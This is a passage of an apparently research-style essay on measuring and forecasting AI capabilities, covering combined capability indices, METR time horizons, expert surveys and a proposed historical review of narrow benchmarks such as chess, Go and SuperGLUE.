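To check how well the trend predicts, Ho and colleagues extended it from September 2024 using only the data available by then. The result slightly underestimated the following year's best models. They had chosen the date as a hard case, just before companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. The prediction was better than the forecasts for MATH, but it covered only one year, chosen in hindsight, and it predicted an estimate of ability, not an event.

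They also found that progress had nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024. When they ran the same detection method on artificial data with no change in speed, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. METR's separate measurements also suggest an acceleration in 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely.

### What a single ability score leaves out

The formula gives each model one number for ability, which hides the model's strengths and weaknesses. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra had the highest overall index at 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164. Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record. The overall ranking therefore depends on how many tests of each kind are in the index.

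Other mixtures of tests rank models differently. In a September 2026 index by Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53. Even splitting one test into two can affect a scale like Epoch AI's. Ho and colleagues use the average score on each benchmark, so dividing a benchmark into two equal halves would make its questions count about twice as much.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the single number is a simplification but defend it by how well it predicts scores. Its predictions accounted on average for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The remaining errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found that two numbers per model explained most of the variation. The second mainly reflected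 whether a model was good at code but weak at vision and mathematics, and the analyst named it "Claudiness" because that profile was so typical of Claude models.

Epoch AI has responded with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The LessWrong post *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the scale with four abilities and human baselines. It first places people and models on one line, then calls this "arguably quite objectionable". A scale with more abilities describes a model better, but it requires more overlapping scores, and a historian will find few of those for older systems.

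A combined scale also has to be recalculated as new scores come in, which can change old values. Fable 5.1 had an index of 164 in Lee's comparison, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it 166 on 23 October, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. New results for Fable 5.1 or for other models could have caused the change. This two-point difference is as large as Astra's lead had been, so a historical series should keep a dated copy of each version.

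The index does not cover the period when models overtook people on GLUE and SuperGLUE, because Epoch AI has too few scores for models released before 2023 and leaves them all out. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* on LessWrong called this a mistake. The reader argued that if the method can track a trend across tests that saturate in future, Epoch AI could show this now by extending the index back through tests that have already saturated. Epoch AI hopes to add earlier models. So far, nobody has tested the scale across the change from fine-tuned models to prompted ones, where overlapping scores are hardest to find.

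Combining tests also doesn't correct the flaws they share. Developers may train models to do well on popular benchmarks, and they choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. But if every test overstates how useful models are, the combined score will too.

Epoch AI examined that possibility by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. They attribute the gap between benchmarks and work partly to the choice of tasks that are easy to grade. A later round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then had the highest index scores. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2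 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Eleven tasks from one small institute cannot represent work in general, but the results show that a top index score does not prove competence at a job.

### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon uses human working time, a more familiar unit than index points, which have no meaning outside their index. METR finds out how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt them. It fits a logistic curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time increases. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a model a 50% chance of success. If a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon is two hours. The model itself may take much less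 time to do a two-hour task.

Ho and colleagues found a close relation between this measure and their own ability scores:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

GPT-4's ability of 1.60 corresponds to a horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 to about three hours. The relation, fitted to roughly 60% of the models and tested on the rest, had an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks with enough data. Agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence today, because Epoch AI now uses METR's results as one of the index's 59 inputs.

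The time horizon has no fixed maximum, but METR can measure it only up to the length of its longest tasks. *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026), an article by The Decoder, reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model completed three of those five, its success rate would be 60% with a standard error of 22 percentage points. METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR would need many more long tasks, and reliable estimates of how long people take to do them, to raise the limit.

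Ho and colleagues extended their trend to predict a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. METR could not use its current tasks to check whether such a forecast had come true.

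## What a historical review of narrow benchmarks could show

Researchers can already check many older forecasts against what happened, but they must wait another two years to check one about October 2028. A historical review would gather narrow benchmarks from several decades, find the forecasts that people based on them, and compare the benchmarks whose trends predicted a milestone with those whose trends did not. Chess and Go are a start, but they are only two cases.

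### Twelve experts and their ratings

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts about the parts of such a review, though they do not propose the review by name. They used the Delphi technique, in which organisers collect answers from a group, summarise them and ask the members to judge the summary. They invited 32 experts, and 15 answered open questions about which research on forecasting AI progress should come first. Twelve of the 15 then rated the resulting topics from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility, though most skipped some.

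| Topic | Importance | Raters | Feasibility | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the literature | 3.88 | 8 | 4.43 | 7 |
| Judging the quality of a benchmark's signal | 4.20 | 9 | 3.44 | 9 |
| Finding the best way to validate forecasts | 4.62 | 8 | 3.84 | 8 |
| Explaining why progress is faster on some metrics | 3.40 | 9 | 3.56 | 9 |

Validating forecasts had the highest importance score of any question. The question of why some metrics improve faster than others, which is close to what a historical review would address, scored below the average of 3.83 for all questions. Literature review scored slightly above the average importance of 3.64 for all methods, but with eight raters, one person lowering their score by two points would erase that lead.

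The group was also self-selected. Five of the 15 had never published on the subject and worked on forecasting platforms, while everyone who declined had published on it. Participants could comment on one another's answers between the two rounds but made only two minor comments, so the exercise was more like two surveys than a discussion. The ratings show that a few well-informed people thought this kind of work worthwhile, but are too noisy to rank it against other projects.

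Gruetzemacher and colleagues make two claims that their own tables don't support. They call literature review the most feasible method, although adjusting forecasts with expert judgement scored 4.60. They also call validating forecasts the most feasible question, although aggregating and reporting metrics scored 4.31.

Their case for reviews does not depend on those rankings. They warn that benchmarks are often poor proxies for human ability in complex tasks such as understanding language, and they advise starting many of their suggested projects with a survey of existing work. They argue that reviews require few resources and that newcomers can learn the field by writing one. This is reasonable for a summary of published papers, but a review that has to recover decades of scores and decide which forecasts came true would take much more labour than one would expect from the feasibility score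 of 4.43.

They also suggested trying to predict the best SuperGLUE score on a date such as 1 January 2021 from the sizes of the largest model and the largest cleaned dataset. A review could still test this with the data available in 2020. Model size would probably have been a poor predictor, since DeBERTa scored higher than T5 with about a seventh as many parameters.

### What earlier reviews left out

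Most reviews explain how benchmarks go wrong. Raji and colleagues wrote a position paper questioning claims to general ability. They discussed a few influential benchmarks, which was enough for that purpose but cannot show how often benchmarks fail. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by a team at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers about 100 critiques from 2014 to 2024 and sorts the problems into nine groups. The team started with well-cited critiques and followed the citations to and from them. They left out earlier work and most papers that introduce a new benchmark.

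A collection of critiques is a biased sample of benchmarks, because people have little reason to critique one that works well for 20 years. The 2014 starting date also excludes the entire period when people forecast the chess milestone. However, the team cites a 2021 survey by Liao and colleagues that found similar faults in fields from computer vision to recommender systems. If the same faults recur across fields, it makes sense to compare narrow benchmarks from different fields.

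*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) is a more systematic review. Bean and colleagues screened the proceedings of leading machine-learning and NLP conferences, annotated 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and used the results to write a checklist for construct validity. They recorded how builders defined and justified each benchmark, but a historical review would also have to record how scores changed afterwards. Akhtar and colleagues came closer to this by studying 14 properties of 60 benchmarks, but they measured saturation only once and did not test forecasts.

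The closest thing to the missing dataset is *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), a collection of AI results made for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. It merged existing collections, including the Swedish chess ratings, Grace's data on six fields and a list of speech-recognition results. The data is organized by problem, such as image classification. Each problem has one or more metrics, and each metric has dated scores from particular teams. The structure has no place for forecasts, and nobody has updated the collection since 2017.

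Eckersley and Nasser could not have favoured benchmarks that became famous after 2017, because they did not know which ones would. Following every metric in their collection to the present would therefore give a fairer sample than starting from today's well-known successes and failures. The sample would still reflect what their sources recorded, which was mostly games, vision, speech and language.

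### What survives of Papers With Code

Papers With Code, which listed 9,327 benchmark leaderboards and supplied the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues studied, would be the obvious place to find more cases, but its owner, Meta, shut it down without notice on 24 and 25 July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026). Codesota offers itself as a replacement, so it has an interest in emphasising the loss, but it also reports that volunteers saved the historical data.

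*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account, describing the lost information, including historical benchmark tables, as not fully recoverable. However, Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and datasets, hosts a copy of the site's public data in its *paperswithcode Archive*. The files date from the end of July 2025, and the evaluation tables have about 2,250 rows. One row may hold several leaderboards, so the row count doesn't show that three-quarters of them are missing. A review team would have to unpack the tables and compare them with Ott and colleagues' older data to find out what is gone. The licence lets anyone reuse the data with credit, according to Coursera's *papers with code*.

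In May 2026 a Hugging Face employee launched a new version of PapersWithCode. A week later it had about 3,000 results, according to *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026). Niels explained in a forum post that AI agents read the papers, that he checks the results himself, and that he had so far included only high-impact papers he knew to be state of the art. This is a sensible way to build a useful website quickly, but a history based on it would contain mostly state-of-the-art results.

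A leaderboard rebuilt from the original papers can miss results and combine ones that aren't comparable. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes a project that builds one for methods that learn from networks of connected items. Its software needs the papers' source files, which are publicly available for about 80% of the papers at three major conferences from 2022 to 2024. A review team could expect worse coverage for the 1980s and 1990s. The software can also merge results that researchers obtained under different conditions, and the paper notes that even people find it hard to tell whether two results are comparable.

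A shared format for benchmark results would help future historians more than present ones, because it can't restore test conditions that old papers never reported. The EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever* stores results from leaderboards, papers and new test runs with the details needed to compare them, down to individual questions where possible.

### Choosing benchmarks and milestones

A review team should choose its benchmarks by a rule that ignores what later happened to them. For example, it could include every benchmark that, at the end of 2017, tested a single kind of task and had results from at least three dates. The team could start with the EFF collection and the Papers With Code files, then add contests with long records, such as the CASP contest for protein structure. A second group, chosen by the same rule with a cutoff at the end of 1990, would cover chess before Deep Blue,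 though far fewer records from that time survive.

The three-date requirement excludes many candidates. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reproduce a table by Ott and colleagues in which 583 of 947 AI tasks, or 62%, have results from three or more dates. The team should keep a list of the excluded benchmarks, because a benchmark that researchers solved at the second attempt or dropped after the first is also part of the history.

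The team also needs a rule for what counts as one benchmark. In the EFF collection, programs had solved the bAbI reading test when they could learn from 10,000 examples per task, but not when they had only 1,000. Solving the same questions with fewer examples is a different achievement, so each version needs its own record. The team could record SuperGLUE's eight tasks separately, as long as it treats them as related cases, because the same few systems produced all their top scores.

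Milestones are harder to choose fairly. A team that looks at a curve first will tend to notice the events that the curve happened to predict. People who have not seen the scores should therefore select the milestones from sources older than the outcomes, such as prizes, public bets and goals that researchers announced. David Levy's 1968 chess bet qualifies because it specified the player, the kind of contest and the deadline. The prizes for Go programs that could beat strong young players with a set handicap also qualify.

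The team would need to define each milestone precisely enough to date it. Chess, for example, would have two outcomes, the match win of 1997 and the higher rating of 2006, and the team would have to match each forecast to the outcome its author meant. Many benchmarks will have no outside milestone. They can still provide evidence about saturation, but the team cannot count them as successful or failed predictions of anything beyond their own scores.

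### Two sample records

The table shows what the team would record about each benchmark, with chess and SuperGLUE filled in. SuperGLUE is there as a comparison.

| Property | Chess | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of benchmark | Narrow | Suite of eight tasks |
| Forecast to test | Ray Kurzweil, 1990 | Metaculus forecasters, 1 November 2020 |
| Type of scale | Elo ratings, no known maximum | Average percentage, at most 100 |
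| Human anchor | The champion's rating, which changes with each result | 89.8, combined from several small studies |
| Milestone | Beating the world champion in a match | Passing 89.8 on the leaderboard |
| Outside the benchmark? | Yes | No |
| Research effort | IBM team from 1989, makers of commercial programs | Large companies, including Google and Microsoft |
| Test size | Many rated games, but only six in the match | Eight test sets, such as 500 items in COPA and 3,245 in BoolQ |
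| Revisions | New hardware for the Swedish ratings in 2008 | New format for the GLUE pronoun task before launch |
| Years of headroom | No known limit | At most about 0.9 |
| Predicted date | 1998 | 11 March 2021 |
| Actual date | May 1997 | 30 December 2020 |

A benchmark's years of headroom are the gap between the best score and the ceiling, divided by the recent gain per year. SuperGLUE's best score rose from 71.5 at launch to 89.3 about 18 months later, in the autumn of 2020, a gain of about 12 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached 100 in about 11 more months, but it rose by only about two points over the next two years. The calculation assumes that scores keep rising at the same speed and that 100 is attainable, and both assumptions were probably wrong.

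A better estimate would use the real ceiling, but that is rarely known. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) estimates ceilings by fitting S-shaped curves to models' scores over time. For MMLU, the fitted curve levels off at 94%, which agrees well with the audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a similar method gives an impossible ceiling of 104%. The team should use audits where they exist and treat fitted ceilings as guesses.

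The review's data on research effort will be its least reliable. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) tried to classify the entries on two SWE-bench leaderboards using submitted files and web searches, but dropped a planned comparison of countries because many entries did not make the country clear. If that information is missing for a popular leaderboard of the 2020s, nobody will reconstruct the budgets of 1980s speech laboratories precisely. The review team could record rougher signs of effort, such as how many groups published results each year and whether a large company had joined.

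Two people should fill in each record separately so the team can measure how often they disagree. Whoever judges research effort and changes in method should see only documents from before the forecast's target date, to avoid hindsight bias.

### When a forecast counts as correct

An error of a given number of years is worse in a short forecast than in a long one, so the team could measure error as the ratio of the predicted wait to the actual wait. Kurzweil's forecast implied a wait of eight years and the actual wait was seven, so he was off by a factor of 8/7, or about 1.1.

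| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon on chess, 1957 | 10 years | 40 years | 4.0, too early |
| Kurzweil on chess, 1990 | 8 years | 7 years | 1.1, too late |
| Russell and Norvig on chess, 1995 | 2 years | 2 years | 1.0 |
| Nick Bostrom on Go, 2014 | 10 years | about 2 years | 5, too late |
| Metaculus on SuperGLUE, November 2020 | 130 days | 59 days | 2.2, too late |

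A forecast could reasonably count as correct if the factor is at most 1.5 in either direction. An event expected in 12 years would then have to happen between 8 and 18 years after the forecast. The choice of 1.5 is arbitrary, so the team should fix it before looking at the results and then repeat the analysis with other values. Some forecasts can be judged even if the event has not happened. If someone in 2010 expected an event by 2020 and it still has not happened in 2026, the factor is already at least 1.6 and the forecast has failed.

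The factor penalizes very short forecasts too heavily. An error of 71 days hardly matters to most people, but it makes the Metaculus forecast look worse than it was. Counting only forecasts made at least a year before the event would avoid this, and it would remove SuperGLUE from the count. Many older forecasts will also drop out because, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues report, most existing long-range forecasts were too vague to evaluate rigorously.

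The team should also check whether the scores improved the forecasts, by comparing them with a simple method that ignores scores and assumes the remaining wait will be as long as the record so far. Chess programs were about 33 years old in 1990, so this method would have predicted a victory in 2023, and Kurzweil's forecast was far closer. In Go, about 30 years of results would have pointed to 2044. Bostrom used the trend and was wrong by a factor of five, but he was still much closer than the simple method. A trend can therefore improve a forecast without making it accurate enough for planning.

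Few people published dated forecasts from narrow benchmarks, but the team can create more by applying a fixed rule to old data. For each past year, it might fit a straight line to the previous ten years of scores and extend it to the milestone. For chess, this would show whether a forecaster in 1975 or 1985 would also have come close to the actual date. These reconstructed forecasts must use only scores that were available at the time. The team should report them separately from published forecasts, because they test only a method of extrapolation, while published forecasts also test people's judgement about when to trust it.

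### Hypotheses and how they could fail

The cases so far suggest several explanations, and each implies a comparison that could prove it wrong.

| Hypothesis | Comparison | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Trends predict well while methods and effort stay steady | Forecasts made with and without recorded signs of change | Errors are as large without signs of change as with them |
| Scales without a maximum give better forecasts | Open scales and capped scales with plenty of headroom | Errors are about equal |
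| A human anchor fixed beforehand improves milestone forecasts | Milestones with and without such an anchor | Errors are about equal |
| Low scores at launch delay saturation | Benchmarks from the same field and period with different starting scores | Low starters become crowded near the ceiling just as soon |
| Larger tests separate the best systems for longer | Gaps between top systems, in percentage points, on large and small tests of equal age | Gaps shrink at the same speed |

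The steady-inputs hypothesis is the most valuable because forecasters could act on it. If recorded signs of change reliably came before breaks in the trend, forecasters could widen their ranges as soon as they saw one. The signs would not help if they appeared all the time, including before trends that continued, so the team has to count false alarms as well as missed breaks.

Go is already evidence against a strong version of the open-scale hypothesis, but a weaker version could still be true if open scales fail less often than capped ones. The comparison needs capped benchmarks on which scores are still far below the maximum, because those with scores near the maximum will obviously do worse.

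The launch-score hypothesis comes from advice to benchmark designers. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models start at between 0.1% and 10%, and regards a test that starts at 80% as already dead. It reports that Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, would go further and write questions so hard that a model three times better would still score zero. Two benchmarks point the other way. FrontierMath's Tier 4 started at about 5% and was nearly saturated after 14 months, while SuperGLUE started at 71.5 and lasted about 20 months before models passed the human score. But progress may have been faster in 2026 than in 2020, so the review has to compare benchmarks from the same period.

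A benchmark on which every system scores zero is also useless for forecasting until scores begin to rise, because it cannot show whether systems are improving. Designers who want a test to last and forecasters who want an early signal therefore need different starting scores, unless the test's questions vary widely in difficulty.

### Too few milestones and too many gaps

Few benchmark milestones have both a clear date and an earlier forecast. If a review covered 20 of them and 10 of the forecasts were correct, the exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate would run from about 27% to 73%. That result would not show whether trend-based forecasts are usually right or usually wrong. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points on either side would take about 100 cases.

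Comparisons between groups are even weaker. If 7 of 10 forecasts succeeded with steady inputs and 3 of 10 succeeded without them, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Finding no difference would not refute a hypothesis either, because with five successes in each group of ten, the true rates could still differ by more than 40 points. The team would need about 22 cases in each group for equal rates to rule out a 30-point advantage. The hypotheses about saturation are easier to test because hundreds of benchmarks can provide data.

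Some cases also share a cause. Neural networks changed Go, speech recognition and image recognition within about five years, so failed forecasts in those three fields are not independent evidence. The team can group cases by the method that changed them, then leave out one group at a time and check whether a conclusion still holds.

Survivorship bias affects both benchmarks and forecasts. Long records exist mainly for tests that stayed in the news, and people mainly quote old forecasts that came true or failed badly. Choosing benchmarks from an old list partly corrects the bias in benchmarks. For forecasts, the team could search complete sources, such as every issue of a computer-chess magazine between two dates, and count every prediction. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to an earlier study of technology forecasts that grouped AI with computers, and suggest obtaining its data and separating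 out the AI forecasts.

Hindsight is harder to remove, because everyone on the team will know how chess and Go turned out. The team should use those two cases, and SuperGLUE, to develop the rules, then publish the rules and hypotheses before testing them on benchmarks whose histories its members have not studied. The review would lose its best-known success, because chess would no longer count towards the success rate, but the remaining result would be more credible.

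Missing scores can create a break in a trend or hide one. In a spot check by Ott and colleagues, Papers With Code had only about a third of the record-setting results, and a curve missing the rest will show fewer and larger jumps. Researchers can rerun old programs that still exist, as one did with versions of the chess program Stockfish. Eckersley and Nasser suggest something similar for the Loebner Prize, a conversation contest whose questions change every year. If the organisers also gave each year's questions to earlier winners, results would be comparable across years.

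Old methods may also have been better than their published scores suggest. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* compares results for MLPs, a simple type of neural network. In 57.3% of the papers that report results on the Cornell dataset, every other kind of method tested scored lower than the best MLP result from any paper. Some apparent gains from new methods may therefore come from comparing them with poorly tuned versions of old ones. Before crediting a new method with a jump in scores, the team should check whether someone later got the same score with the earlier method.

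### Whether narrow history applies to general models

A sceptic could accept all of this and still call the review irrelevant to current AI. Chess programs could only play chess, and their ratings rose because people worked on chess. A new language model can raise the best scores in mathematics, programming and translation at once. Those scores depend on the developer's total spending and on training methods shared across tasks, so the number of people working on any one benchmark matters less than it used to.

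*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives this argument some support. It collects scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025 and finds that scores on tests of quite different skills rose together. If one general ability drives them all, 20 current benchmarks are closer to one independent case than to 20. The set of useful tests also keeps changing as models near the maximum score on older ones, so it is hard to follow any single measure for long.

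However, the evidence for a single cause is weak. Only 42% of the possible scores are available, and the paper describes its statistical conclusions as provisional. Any two quantities that rise over time will be correlated, even without a common cause. A better test is whether models that are unusually strong for their release date on one benchmark are also unusually strong on the others. Claude and GPT models have different profiles in programming and mathematics, which suggests that this is only partly true.

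Tests of general models also have the ordinary faults of measurement. A wrong answer key limits the scores of large language models and single-task programs alike, and a test of 100 questions is just as noisy for both. The history of narrow benchmarks should therefore still be informative about ceilings, test sizes and human baselines. It is a much worse guide to how fast scores will rise. Chess programs gained 50 rating points a year because of a particular relation between computing power and search, and nothing suggests that language models follow the same one.

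The review could test how well its results carry over to newer benchmarks. The team would use only benchmarks from before 2018, when GPT and BERT appeared, to estimate which properties went with good forecasts, then apply the result unchanged to later benchmarks. If the same properties still separated good forecasts from bad, that would be evidence against the sceptic's view. If they did no better than guessing, forecasters should stop citing chess as a reason to trust a current trend.

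This test needs ten years of scores, so it cannot be used on benchmarks that saturate in one to three years. For recent models, the team would have to use shorter records or combined scales such as Epoch AI's index.
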